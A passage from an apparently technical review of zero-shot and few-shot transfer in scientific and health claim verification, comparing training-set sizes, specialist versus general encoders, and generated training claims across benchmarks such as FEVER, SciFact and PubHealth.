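A better picture of the effect of size comes from an experiment that Pan and colleagues ran for another purpose. They generated new training claims for each target dataset and wanted to compare them with an equal number of FEVER claims, so they trained models on random subsets of FEVER. They made six claims for each piece of evidence in the target dataset. They don't give the size of the subsets, but multiplying the number of training examples by six gives a reasonable estimate. Together with the 800-example control and the full dataset, this makes three points on a curve:

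| Tested on | 800 FEVER examples | FEVER subset | Estimated size of the subset | All 145,327 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact sentences | 19.64 | 47.57 | 5,200 | 56.15 |
| SciFact abstracts | 20.01 | 32.42 | 5,200 | 44.98 |
| Climate-FEVER passages | 21.78 | 37.14 | 6,600 | 44.98 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 13.66 | 45.64 | 36,800 | 48.70 |
| PubHealth | 24.57 | 20.69 | 50,200 | 21.61 |

On SciFact sentences, about three quarters of the total gain comes from increasing the training set from 800 to roughly 5,200 examples. The remaining 140,000 examples add 8.6 points, or a little under two points per doubling. Across the four SciFact and Climate-FEVER targets, the gain beyond roughly 5,200 examples is 1.5 to 2.6 points per doubling. These figures are rough because they come from single runs.

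The steep early part of the curve is harder to interpret because it compares a model that failed to train with one that trained properly, and the change between the two may be sudden. Longer training might have raised the scores at 800 examples considerably.

More FEVER training data doesn't improve performance on PubHealth. The model trained on 800 examples scores 24.57 by labeling nearly every claim "supported", and models trained on far more data score about three or four points lower. The latter have learned FEVER's task, but FEVER's definition of "not enough information" (NEI) doesn't fit PubHealth.

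The curve has a similar shape when FEVER-trained models are tested on FEVER. In 2018, before BERT, Thorne and colleagues trained two models on increasing amounts of data. One was a decomposable attention model, which matches words in the claim to words in the evidence, and the other was a small network that used word counts and a measure of word overlap. They trained each model five times at each data size from different random starting points, kept the version that did best on the development set, and tested it with gold evidence.

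With fewer than 6,000 training examples, the attention model's accuracy was unstable, even when taking the best of five runs. Above that, each doubling of the training set raised its accuracy by about the same amount, and it overtook the simpler model. Neither model had BERT's pretraining, so the 6,000-example threshold probably doesn't apply to newer models.

### Ten times as much data from the same dataset

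Kumar provides a cleaner test of training-set size, because both models used the same dataset and the one trained on fewer examples clearly learned. Kumar trained the smaller "base" version of BioLinkBERT, a biomedical encoder, on either 1,008 or all 10,590 of HealthVer's training examples. Mosbach and colleagues found that the base version of BERT had no failed training runs, which may explain why about a thousand examples were enough here.

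| BioLinkBERT trained on HealthVer | 1,008 examples | 10,590 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, macro-F1 | 62.4 | 81.9 | 19.5 |
| HealthVer, F1 on refuted claims | 47.7 | 77.4 | 29.7 |
| SciFact, macro-F1 | 53.3 | 60.8 | 7.5 |
| SciFact, F1 on refuted claims | 21.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

Training on ten times as much data added 19.5 points on HealthVer and 7.5 on SciFact, so a little over a third of the gain transferred. The gap between the two gains is largest for refuted claims. The larger training set made the model much better at identifying refuted claims in HealthVer but helped little with those in SciFact, even though both datasets check biomedical claims against research abstracts. Part of the SciFact gain comes from NEI claims, which have no evidence text in Kumar's version, so it partly reflects how the model responds to an empty field.

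PubHealth shows almost the same pattern. It is the only dataset in Pan and colleagues' control that lost most of its examples in the cut and on which the model trained successfully. Increasing the training set from 800 examples to 8,370, also about tenfold, raised the model's score on PubHealth by 20 points, from 52.05 to 72.10. The average gain on the seven other test sets was 9.7 points, with gains of 18 and 20 on the two versions of SciFact and between 4 and 8 on the other five.

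HealthVer also benefits more than other scientific datasets from having its own full training set. In *MultiVerS*, models trained on other datasets and then on a few target examples generally came within 10 F1 points of models trained on the full target set for SciFact and COVID-Fact, but the gap was about 20 points for HealthVer. The researchers suggest this is because HealthVer's claims are more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that HealthVer has about 13 times as many training examples as SciFact, so a model trained on only a few of them misses more data.

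### Larger datasets that transfer worse

VitaminC is the largest source, but in the three-verdict test FEVER beats it on four of the five natural targets with fewer than half as many examples, so size is not the main factor. The two-verdict test also includes FoolMeTwice, which is much smaller. The sizes below leave out NEI claims, and the VitaminC figure is an estimate from its label shares.

| Tested on, two verdicts | Trained on VitaminC (about 315,000) | FEVER sentences (about 110,000) | FoolMeTwice (10,419) |
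|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER passages | 62.80 | 74.71 | 71.38 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 54.59 | 80.21 | 78.24 |
| SciFact abstracts | 62.37 | 75.12 | 69.22 |
| SciFact sentences | 69.31 | 87.37 | 84.19 |
| PubHealth | 55.32 | 58.25 | 56.81 |
| COVID-Fact | 70.32 | 63.99 | 58.68 |
| FAVIQ | 62.98 | 61.64 | 59.23 |
| Average | 62.5 | 71.6 | 68.3 |

VitaminC has about 30 times as many examples as FoolMeTwice, but models trained on it do worse on five of the seven targets, including Climate-FEVER sentences, where they score 24 points lower. Models trained on FEVER, which has ten times as much data as FoolMeTwice, do better than those trained on FoolMeTwice on all seven targets, but by an average of only 3.4 points.

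VitaminC's examples come in sets with nearly identical wording, so a model probably learns less from each additional one than from a new FEVER claim. This explanation fits the two targets where VitaminC does best, COVID-Fact and FAVIQ. COVID-Fact's false claims differ from true ones by a replaced word, and many of FAVIQ's involve an entity very close to the correct one. Training on near-identical passages with different verdicts gives a model a lot of practice at noticing such small changes, but that may be less useful for a web claim about the climate.

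Among natural datasets, too, a model trained on less data can transfer better. Climate-FEVER sentences provide only about 2,200 examples once NEI is removed, while FAVIQ provides 17,008. The Climate-FEVER model beats the FAVIQ model on SciFact sentences (72.08 against 52.64), SciFact abstracts (66.72 against 59.08) and PubHealth (55.54 against 40.15), and loses only on COVID-Fact. All these datasets differ in more than size, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect, but they show that other differences can outweigh a tenfold or thirtyfold advantage in size.

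Wadden and colleagues compared training sets for SciFact directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different data, gave it the evidence sentences that annotators had picked, and measured how often it chose the right one of three verdicts:

| Training data | Accuracy on SciFact's development set |
|---|---|
| FEVER | 67.6% |
| Snopes claims | 71.3% |
| SciFact | 75.7% |
| FEVER, then SciFact | 81.9% |

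A model trained on the Snopes collection was 3.7 points more accurate on SciFact than one trained on FEVER, which has about 29 times as many claims. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019) describes the Snopes collection, which contains 6,422 claims and 16,509 text snippets that the site's fact-checkers had quoted as evidence. Crowd workers marked whether each snippet agreed with the claim, refuted it or took no stance. On this collection, FEVER-trained models did barely better than always giving the same verdict.

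That gap is about a dozen development examples, which is within sampling error, and Wadden and colleagues note that Snopes did slightly worse than FEVER in their complete system. The two are best treated as equal, so FEVER's extra data brought little benefit. One possible reason is that 45% of the Snopes snippets take no stance, so training on them gives a model many examples of real but inconclusive evidence, which FEVER doesn't provide.

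Training on SciFact's own 809 claims gave better results than training on either larger dataset. In two other studies, training on FEVER matched or beat training on SciFact alone, but the models trained on SciFact in those studies look undertrained. Pan and colleagues' model reached an F1 of only 18 on refuted claims, while Kumar's BioLinkBERT, trained on 1,008 SciFact examples, reached 76. Kumar's version of the dataset makes NEI easy to spot, which helps but seems unlikely to explain all of the 58-point gap. FEVER seems to be as good as SciFact's own data only when the model trained on SciFact is weak. Wadden and colleagues gave about half of the NEI training claims no evidence text. If they treated the development claims the same way, models trained on SciFact had a small advantage.

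A model trained on FEVER and then SciFact scored 6.2 points higher than one trained on SciFact alone. The SciFact-only model had answered NEI in 36 of the 44 cases that only the other model got right. Wadden and colleagues think FEVER taught the model to recognise general signs of support, such as the phrase "is associated with", that don't depend on scientific vocabulary.

Training on FEVER's large amount of Wikipedia data helped the model judge evidence, but it didn't help the model pick out the sentences in an abstract that bear on a claim. On that task, training on SciFact alone gave an F1 of 72.1, training on FEVER and then SciFact gave 69.7, and training on FEVER alone gave 48.4. The sentences that the FEVER model missed generally contained science-specific terms.

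### More examples or a more capable model

Kumar also fine-tuned three small language models on the same 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested them on SciFact. Mistral-7B scored 69.3, compared with 60.8 for the BioLinkBERT model trained on all 10,590 examples. The two models score nearly the same on supported claims (77.8 and 77.9) and on NEI (74.3 and 75.3), so the difference comes from refuted claims, where Mistral's F1 is 55.7 and BioLinkBERT's is 29.1.

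Kumar concludes that the choice of model matters more than the amount of data. That holds for this pair, but a language model isn't always the better choice. With the same 1,008 examples, Phi-3-mini scored 59.2, BioLinkBERT 53.3, and Qwen2.5-3B 37.9.

Some newer systems need little training data because a large pretrained model makes the final decision. *ClaimPKG* (2025) describes one that checks claims against DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. A small fine-tuned language model turns the claim into a pattern to look up, and a model with 70 billion parameters gives the verdict. The researchers trained the small model on 100 to 10,000 examples. With 100, the whole system was 79.35% accurate using one small model and 77.62% accurate using another. Accuracy rose until about 5,000 examples and then fell, which the researchers put down to overfitting. These figures show how much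 data a model needs to learn to write good patterns. The large model could already judge evidence, so they don't show how much data a model would need to learn that.

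## Changing the text a model was pretrained on

Several groups have pretrained encoders on millions of scientific papers, and a FEVER-trained model built on one of them might verify claims about drugs or genes more accurately. Pan and colleagues report that two such encoders raise transfer scores by 21% and 13%. More than half of each gain comes from one training set on which ordinary BERT did very badly. A larger general encoder usually does better than either scientific one.

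### Three specialist encoders

BioBERT starts from BERT, which was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued that pretraining on 4.5 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and 13.5 billion words of full-text articles. They kept BERT's vocabulary, the list of words and word pieces into which it splits its input, so that they could reuse BERT's weights. That vocabulary suits general text, but it splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces, none of which means anything by itself, so the model has to learn what the whole sequence refers to.

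In *SCIBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained an encoder from scratch on full scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical. They also built its vocabulary from scientific text, and only 42% of the entries appear in BERT's. On a range of scientific tasks, SciBERT scored 2.1 points of F1 higher than BERT on average. A version that kept BERT's vocabulary and started from BERT's weights gained about 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from pretraining on the papers.

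BioMedRoBERTa is the base-size RoBERTa with further pretraining on 2.68 million biomedical papers. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) measured how well the model predicted hidden words in biomedical text before and after this further pretraining. The loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability it gave to the correct word rose from about 27% to 37%. Further pretraining on news articles didn't lower the loss on news, probably because RoBERTa had already seen a lot of news.

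They also tested whether extra pretraining on unrelated text would help. On a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, RoBERTa scored 81.9 without extra pretraining, 84.2 after extra pretraining on biomedical text, and 79.4 after extra pretraining on Amazon reviews. Unrelated text made the model worse on most of their eight tasks.

### What specialist text could add

None of these three papers tested claim verification, so the gains may not carry over to it. Wadden and colleagues looked at SciFact claims that their system got wrong and listed the abilities it lacked, including background knowledge. For example, a model has to connect *Drosophila* with fruit flies to recognize that a study of *Drosophila* supports the claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. An encoder pretrained on a million biomedical papers has probably learned this connection.

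Other errors have less to do with vocabulary. In one example, the claim is that inhibiting an enzyme impairs fat production, but the evidence is that suppressing it increased fat production. The model has to recognise that these effects are opposite. Another claim requires the model to infer that a protein helps tumours grow if removing it shrinks them. Biomedical papers contain many sentences of this kind, but predicting hidden words in them doesn't directly train a model to compare two statements.

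### BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT at the same size

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT on three Wikipedia training sets and tested each model zero-shot. The three encoders are the same size, so they differ mainly in their pretraining. The table shows the average macro-F1 over five targets (PubHealth and the two versions each of Climate-FEVER and SciFact). The last column gives the RoBERTa-large scores from their main experiment.

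| Trained on | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER passages | 17.6 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| FEVER sentences | 33.4 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| VitaminC | 36.6 | 38.8 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Average | 29.2 | 35.4 | 32.9 | 36.1 |

The reported improvements of 21.39% for BioBERT and 12.69% for SciBERT are relative gains in the bottom row, equal to 6.2 and 3.7 points of macro-F1.

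About 61% of BioBERT's gain, and 67% of SciBERT's, comes from the models trained on FEVER passages. BERT trained on these passages scores as low as 3.20, on PubHealth. A model that always answers NEI would average 16.0 over the five targets. BERT averages 17.6 and is within four points of that model on each target. The same BERT model scored 64.04 on FEVER sentences, so the training itself had worked, but BERT seems to have answered NEI to almost anything that didn't look like Wikipedia. BioBERT did this less, which is a real improvement, but FEVER passages transfer worst of the three training sets and would be an unlikely choice for a new field.

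Without that training set, BioBERT's gain falls to 3.6 points (10.4%) and SciBERT's to 1.8 points (5.2%). These remaining gains are unevenly spread, as the scores of the models trained on FEVER sentences show:

| Tested on | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER passages | 35.39 | 40.58 | 35.50 | 44.98 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 26.49 | 39.01 | 35.68 | 48.70 |
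| SciFact abstracts | 39.27 | 36.83 | 34.24 | 44.98 |
| SciFact sentences | 39.72 | 38.36 | 39.46 | 56.15 |
| PubHealth | 25.95 | 37.61 | 36.46 | 21.61 |

BioBERT and SciBERT both score slightly lower than BERT on SciFact, whose evidence consists of biomedical abstracts. If biomedical knowledge were behind the gains, they should be largest there. BioBERT gains most on PubHealth and on Climate-FEVER sentences, where the evidence comes from Wikipedia and the topic is outside its specialist text. On both, BERT scores within a point of a model that gives every claim the same verdict.

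When the models are trained on VitaminC, BioBERT beats BERT by 5.2 points on SciFact sentences, while SciBERT is level with BERT. On PubHealth, BioBERT scores 19.44 and BERT 22.21, whereas BioBERT led by 12 points when the models were trained on FEVER sentences. These are single runs, so small differences on SciFact could easily be noise. Whether changing the pretraining text helps or hurts also depends on the training set.

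The specialist encoders do worse on Wikipedia targets, though it is unclear by how much. Pan and colleagues report losses of 2.6% for BioBERT and 17.7% for SciBERT. Recalculating from their table, with the method that reproduces their gains, gives losses of only 1.8% and 4.5%. Leaving out the models trained on FEVER passages, as before, raises these to 7.8% and 10.6%. SciBERT probably loses more because it never saw Wikipedia in pretraining, whereas BioBERT started from the weights of BERT, which did.

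### After a few examples from the target

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on 50 target examples per verdict. This is the average macro-F1 over the same five targets:

| Trained first on | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER passages | 37.1 | 48.7 | 46.5 | 53.4 |
| FEVER sentences | 45.7 | 46.5 | 48.8 | 58.1 |
| VitaminC | 47.7 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 53.0 |
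| Average | 43.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 54.8 |

BioBERT now leads BERT only after training on FEVER passages, and the two encoders are level with the other two training sets. On Climate-FEVER sentences, BioBERT's 12.5-point zero-shot lead after training on FEVER sentences becomes a 1.7-point deficit. BERT can't learn much climate science from 150 examples, but it can learn how often a dataset uses NEI. BioBERT's zero-shot lead on that target therefore probably came from a better guess about label frequencies and had little to do with knowledge of the subject.

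The evidence for SciBERT is stronger. After training on FEVER sentences or VitaminC and then on the target examples, it beats BERT by 2.9 to 6.3 points on both versions of SciFact. This would be expected if knowledge of scientific language becomes useful once the model has learned how the dataset applies its labels.

### Specialist text against a larger model

RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as the other encoders and was pretrained on a much larger amount of general text than BERT. After training on a few target examples, it beats both specialist encoders, BioBERT and SciBERT, in 12 of the 15 combinations of training set and target. Its zero-shot lead is less consistent. On SciFact sentences, it leads both by about 17 points when trained on FEVER sentences, nearly ties with BioBERT when trained on VitaminC (50.55 against 50.71), and scores below both when trained on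 FEVER passages (28.10 against 35.85 and 35.53). It also does much worse than both on PubHealth when trained on FEVER sentences.

This comparison mixes size with the amount and kind of pretraining text. Wadden and colleagues ran a cleaner one when they fine-tuned four encoders on SciFact's own training claims and tested them on its development set:

| Encoder | Size | Specialist text | Verdict accuracy | F1 for picking evidence sentences |
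|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | base | no | 62.9% | 70.8 |
| SciBERT | base | yes | 69.2% | 74.4 |
| BioMedRoBERTa | base | yes | 71.7% | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | large | no | 75.7% | 72.1 |

RoBERTa-base and BioMedRoBERTa are the best-controlled pair because BioMedRoBERTa is RoBERTa-base with extra biomedical pretraining. That pretraining raised accuracy by 8.8 points, or about 28 more correct verdicts out of 321. This is about two thirds of the 12.8 points gained by moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large on this dataset, although both figures carry a few points of sampling error. Pan and colleagues didn't include BioMedRoBERTa, so their results don't show whether its advantage would remain after training on Wikipedia claims.

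The encoders rank differently at picking out the sentences in an abstract that bear on the claim. SciBERT does best, but all four are within four points. Finding the relevant sentences depends more on recognising technical terms, while judging whether they support the claim depends on working out how two statements relate. Wadden and colleagues still used RoBERTa-large for both steps because that combination gave the best results on the whole task.

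*QMUL-SDS at SCIVER* (Zeng and Zubiaga, 2021) describes an entry to a competition on SciFact that used BioBERT to find abstracts and evidence sentences, and RoBERTa-large to give verdicts. BioBERT selected sentences with an F1 of 69.6, compared with 67.6 for the RoBERTa-large component it replaced, though the training method also changed. The large and base versions of BioBERT scored the same.

They also tried continuing BioBERT's pretraining on SciFact's unlabelled abstracts, a form of specialisation that takes less compute and that Gururangan and colleagues had recommended. F1 for finding abstracts rose from 72.4 to 74.2, but sentence selection didn't improve.

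Other competitors gained more from using larger models. *Overview and Insights from the SCIVER Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (Wadden and Lo, 2021) reports one team's comparison of models that judged claims against gold evidence. RoBERTa-large scored an F1 of 80.2, and T5-3B, a general model about ten times its size, scored 88.2.

### Health claims and other scientific tasks

Kotonya and Toni found a clearer benefit from specialist pretraining when they introduced PubHealth. They fine-tuned four encoders on 9,466 of its claims, using its original four labels. The evidence for each claim was five sentences that a separate model had picked from the fact-checking or news article, which made the task harder than reading the journalist's judgment.

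| Encoder | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.93 | 66.02% |
| BioBERT, first version | 64.57 | 65.18% |
| BioBERT, second version | 67.48 | 68.89% |
| SciBERT | 70.52 | 69.73% |

SciBERT beats BERT by 6.6 points of macro-F1 but only 3.7 points of accuracy, or about 44 of 1,183 test claims. The two gaps may differ because the rarest label, "unproven", covers about 3% of the claims but counts for a quarter of the macro-F1. The two versions of BioBERT differ by nearly as much as the better one differs from BERT. The first was pretrained on abstracts and full articles, the second on abstracts alone but for about twice as many steps. The first version's accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's, so biomedical pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain even on health claims.

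Larger comparisons on other scientific tasks also give mixed results. Hong, Ajith and colleagues (2022), in *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science*, compared 14 encoders on 12 tasks, such as finding the names of chemicals in a text or classifying the relation between two of them. Biomedicine was the only field in which a specialist encoder consistently beat the others by more than one point of F1, the threshold below which they counted a gain as insignificant. That encoder was PubMedBERT, another one pretrained on biomedical papers. In computer science and materials science, specialist pretraining gave no consistent advantage.

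On Hong and colleagues' biomedical tasks, PubMedBERT also beat BERT-Large, a general model three times its size, by 1.7 to 3.7 points. But on SciFact, the larger general encoder predicted verdicts better than both specialist encoders. Most of the biomedical tasks require a model to recognise names, and the results resemble SciFact's sentence-selection results more than its verdict results. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether models can decide if one text follows from another, which is the task most similar to claim verification, and they list it as future work.

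More specialist text didn't reliably help either. Hong and colleagues pretrained one encoder on 2.2 billion tokens of scientific papers and another of the same size on 221 billion. Their scores were within a point of each other on 8 of the 12 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that fine-tuning can supply domain knowledge missing from the pretraining text. That would help a model fine-tuned on plenty of labelled claims from the target dataset, but in zero-shot transfer the model gets none.

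### Specialist encoders and general language models

By 2026, the alternative to a specialist encoder was often a general language model that could judge claims without fine-tuning. Kumar tested both, using BioLinkBERT as the specialist. The table adds macro-F1 scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which received instructions but no training examples, to those for BioLinkBERT.

| Model | Tested on SciFact | Tested on HealthVer |
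|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT, 1,008 SciFact examples | 87.5 | 31.5 |
| BioLinkBERT, 1,008 HealthVer examples | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| BioLinkBERT, 10,590 HealthVer examples | 60.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 85.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 77.9 | 42.4 |

BioLinkBERT beats both general models on the dataset it was trained on and does worse than both on the other. GPT-4o leads it by 22 points on HealthVer and by 25 on SciFact, even when BioLinkBERT has trained on all of HealthVer. BioLinkBERT's win on SciFact also depends on the NEI claims, which are easy to spot in Kumar's version of the dataset. On supported and refuted claims alone, BioLinkBERT averages 81.2 and GPT-4o 87.3.

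GPT-5 scored poorly on HealthVer mainly because it often answered NEI when claims were supported, recognising only 8.8% of them. Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of a higher score. General models can also benefit from fine-tuning. Mistral-7B, trained on the same 1,008 examples, beat BioLinkBERT on both datasets.

Kumar didn't test a general encoder of BioLinkBERT's size, so the results can't show what the biomedical pretraining contributed. The closest comparison is a 2024 result that Kumar cites, in which DeBERTa, a general encoder, scored 88 on SciFact and 48 on HealthVer after training on SciFact. BioLinkBERT scored 87.5 and 31.5. The two studies prepared the data differently, but their results give no sign that the specialist encoder transfers better. *VerifAI* (2026), which describes a biomedical search engine that checks its answers against the papers it cites,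 considered four encoders for the checking, all of them general.

A November 2026 comparison appears to favour language models. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a general DeBERTa encoder, already trained on FEVER and other sentence pairs, against three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all without further training. On 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact, a collection of claims from clinical research, Qwen3 8B scored a macro-F1 of 79.4, Llama 3.1 8B 72.0, Mistral 7B 63.9 and the encoder 31.6.

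Much of the encoder's deficit comes from how the researchers combined its answers. The encoder read five sentences separately. The researchers added up its probabilities for "supported" and "refuted", ignored those for NEI, and rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. The system answered NEI only if both shares were below 0.52, and therefore above 0.48, so it could hardly ever give the right answer for the half of the claims that are NEI. The researchers had chosen the threshold on SciFact claims that included no NEI cases. The language models read all five sentences together and could answer NEI freely.

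A model can also specialise through the material it retrieves when it answers. *TrumorGPT* (2025) describes a language model that checks health claims using a graph of facts. It correctly judged 88.5% of 600 health statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and all five general language models in the same test scored above 70%. Its advantage could come from the retrieved facts as much as from its training. Testing the effect of pretraining alone would require comparing a language model with a version of it pretrained further on biomedical text, as Wadden and colleagues did with RoBERTa-base and BioMedRoBERTa. Neither Kumar nor Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues made that comparison.

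## Adding a few target examples or generated ones

Zero-shot transfer uses no labelled claims from the new field, but in practice someone can usually label a hundred or two. Pan and colleagues tested how much that helps by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large models, already trained on a source dataset, on 50 target examples per verdict, 150 in total. The table shows macro-F1 for the models first trained on FEVER sentences.

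| Target | FEVER only | 150 target examples only | FEVER, then 150 target examples | Full target training set | One-label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER passages | 44.98 | 22.74 | 55.13 | 44.61 | 21.3 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 48.70 | 10.75 | 51.84 | 62.54 | 26.0 |
| SciFact abstracts | 44.98 | 17.24 | 66.12 | 52.25 | 20.0 |
| SciFact sentences | 56.15 | 33.38 | 76.39 | 54.27 | 20.0 |
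| PubHealth | 21.61 | 43.62 | 40.90 | 72.10 | 25.0 |

Training on the 150 examples raises the FEVER-trained model's score by 15 points on average, and by about 20 on SciFact sentences. Pan and colleagues write that training on a source dataset before the 150 examples works better than using those examples alone on all five targets, but their table shows this on four. On PubHealth, training on the 150 examples alone gives a score of 43.62, higher than when the model is first trained on any of the three Wikipedia datasets.

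Comparing against models trained on 150 examples alone overstates the benefit of training on FEVER, because most of those models never learned the task. The one for SciFact abstracts scores exactly what always answering NEI would get, and two others are close to or below the one-label score. As with the 800-example training sets, the cause may be too few training steps. The 43-point gap on SciFact sentences therefore reflects both what the model learned from FEVER and the failure, or near failure, of the model it is compared with.

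Training on FEVER plus 150 target examples beats training on the full target training set for the three targets with the smallest training sets (868 examples for each version of SciFact and 1,103 for Climate-FEVER passages). It loses by 11 points on Climate-FEVER sentences, which have 6,140 training examples, and by 31 on PubHealth, which has 8,370. The gain on SciFact is probably overstated, because the model trained on all of SciFact was weak. Wadden and colleagues found that training on FEVER and then SciFact gave a six-point gain over training on SciFact alone.

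### What 150 examples can teach

RoBERTa-large probably learns from the 150 examples how a dataset uses its labels, as BERT seemed to. The examples also make the choice of source matter less. Models trained on FEVER sentences led those trained on FEVER passages by an average of 19 points across the five targets before training on the target examples, and by 5 afterwards.

On SciFact, the models may simply have learned to label any claim without evidence text as NEI. In Kumar's version of the dataset, only the NEI claims lack evidence text, and every model trained on it reached a perfect F1 on NEI. Pan and colleagues don't say what text they gave SciFact's NEI claims, but if they also left it blank, 50 examples would be plenty to learn the rule. Their models trained on other datasets averaged an F1 of 55.7 on SciFact's NEI claims, and raising that to 100 would add 15 points of macro-F1 without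 the models judging evidence any better.

Larger models can use a few examples without training if the examples are in the prompt. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that this raised GPT-4o's score on the ClearFacts test set from 83.3 to 87.3, and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B's score from 67.2 to 73.9. Four other sets of examples, written in the same way, gave nearly the same results.

Fine-tuning a small language model takes more examples but can work better. Kumar's Mistral-7B, trained on 1,008 HealthVer examples, scored 65.2 on HealthVer, against 53.2 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. On SciFact it scored 88.4 against 85.6, a difference that was not statistically significant in Kumar's test. Mistral's lead there came from its perfect score on NEI, while GPT-4o scored nine points higher on refuted claims.

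### FEVER and news claims about COVID-19

Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023), in *Check-COVID*, ran a similar test on 1,504 claims about COVID-19, which they paired with sentences from research abstracts. Annotators had written 1,182 of the claims from news articles, and the other 322 came word for word from the articles. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on other datasets first and then on Check-COVID, and averaged over three random seeds. These are macro-F1 scores on the development set, with gold evidence:

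| Training data | Claims written by annotators | Claims copied from the news |
|---|---|---|
| Check-COVID, same type of claim only | 82.0 | 61.4 |
| FEVER, then the same type | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| FEVER, SciFact, then the same type | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| Check-COVID, both types | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| FEVER, then both types | 82.9 | 80.0 |

The best score for each type of claim comes from a training mixture that includes FEVER. Adding FEVER raises the score on the annotators' claims by less than two points, about the size of the variation between seeds. It raises the score on the copied claims by 24 points, but only when the rest of the training set is about 225 copied claims. The three models trained on those claims alone had scores with a standard deviation of 14 points, so at least one of them probably failed to train.

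Adding the annotators' claims gives a score of 83.1, almost as high as the 85.2 from adding FEVER. When the training set includes both types of claims, starting from FEVER lowers the score on copied claims by three points. That development set has only about 48 claims, so one changed answer moves the score by around two points.

Training on FEVER first seems to help here mostly by reducing the risk of a failed training run, and about a thousand target claims do the same. The choice of first dataset still matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that FEVER transfers best because it is large and includes NEI claims. Starting from COVID-Fact, which has no NEI claims, gave an average of 43.7 on the copied claims, with a standard deviation of 25.

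FEVER helped more with finding evidence. F1 for picking the relevant sentences from an abstract rose from 40.0 to 50.3 on the annotators' claims and from 56.4 to 65.4 on the copied ones. On SciFact, FEVER had slightly lowered that score.

### Claims made from questions and answers

Researchers can also generate target examples. *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called QACG ("question answering for claim generation"), which starts from a passage and uses two copies of the text-generating model BART. The researchers trained one copy to write questions and the other to turn a question and its answer into a statement.

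To make a supported claim, a program finds a name, date or number in the passage and treats it as an answer. One model writes a question with that answer, and a second turns the question and answer into a claim. For example, QACG used a passage that lists Budapest's rankings to produce the claim that the city ranks seventh among Europe's idyllic places to live.

To make a refuted claim, the program starts the same way but replaces the answer with a similar phrase before writing the statement, which produces the claim that Budapest ranks eleventh. For an NEI claim, it adds five other sentences from the same Wikipedia article and asks a question that only those sentences can answer. One such claim was that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, which is true, but the original passage neither supports nor refutes it.

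The verdict therefore follows from how the program built the claim, and no person has to assign it. But the verdict is wrong if the swap picks another correct answer. For example, if the question is who produced *Avatar* and the answer is James Cameron, the swap could pick Jon Landau, who also produced it. Pan, Chen and colleagues found two such cases in a sample of 100 claims.

One study generated almost 800,000 claims from the Wikipedia articles behind FEVER's training set and trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 of them for each verdict. On FEVER's human-written claims, the model reached a macro-F1 of 62.6 with three verdicts, against 87.8 for the same model trained on FEVER. The paper gives this gap as 15.2 points, but its own figures make it 25.2. On supported and refuted claims alone, the gap is 17 points.

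The paper also reports a few-shot test on FEVER-Symmetric, a two-verdict test set designed to contain fewer shortcuts than FEVER. With 50 labelled claims per verdict, the model trained on generated claims scored 78.6, while one not trained on generated claims scored 52.9, hardly better than guessing. The first model had scored 77.1 without any labelled claims, so they added only 1.5 points.

These tests involve no change of field, since the generated and test claims both come from Wikipedia, but the generated claims were simpler. QACG's claims mostly restate one fact from the passage, while 38% of the supported claims in a sample from FEVER needed common sense or background knowledge, such as inferring that someone who has been to Chad has been to Africa.

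### A generator that aims for a verdict

Pan and colleagues applied the idea to new fields in 2023 with a method called BART-gen. They trained BART on FEVER to write a claim from a verdict, a piece of evidence and some names to include. They then gave it evidence from each target dataset, generated six claims per piece with different verdicts and names, and trained RoBERTa-large on the results. BART-gen needs no labelled claims from the target, but the study used evidence that people had already selected or written for the target dataset. In a field with no dataset, someone would have to find suitable passages first.

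| Target | FEVER | BART-gen | FEVER, then 150 target examples | BART-gen, then 150 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER passages | 44.98 | 46.51 | 55.13 | 46.94 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 48.70 | 51.67 | 51.84 | 52.80 |
| SciFact abstracts | 44.98 | 47.80 | 66.12 | 50.10 |
| SciFact sentences | 56.15 | 54.63 | 76.39 | 59.00 |
| PubHealth | 21.61 | 69.82 | 40.90 | 70.45 |

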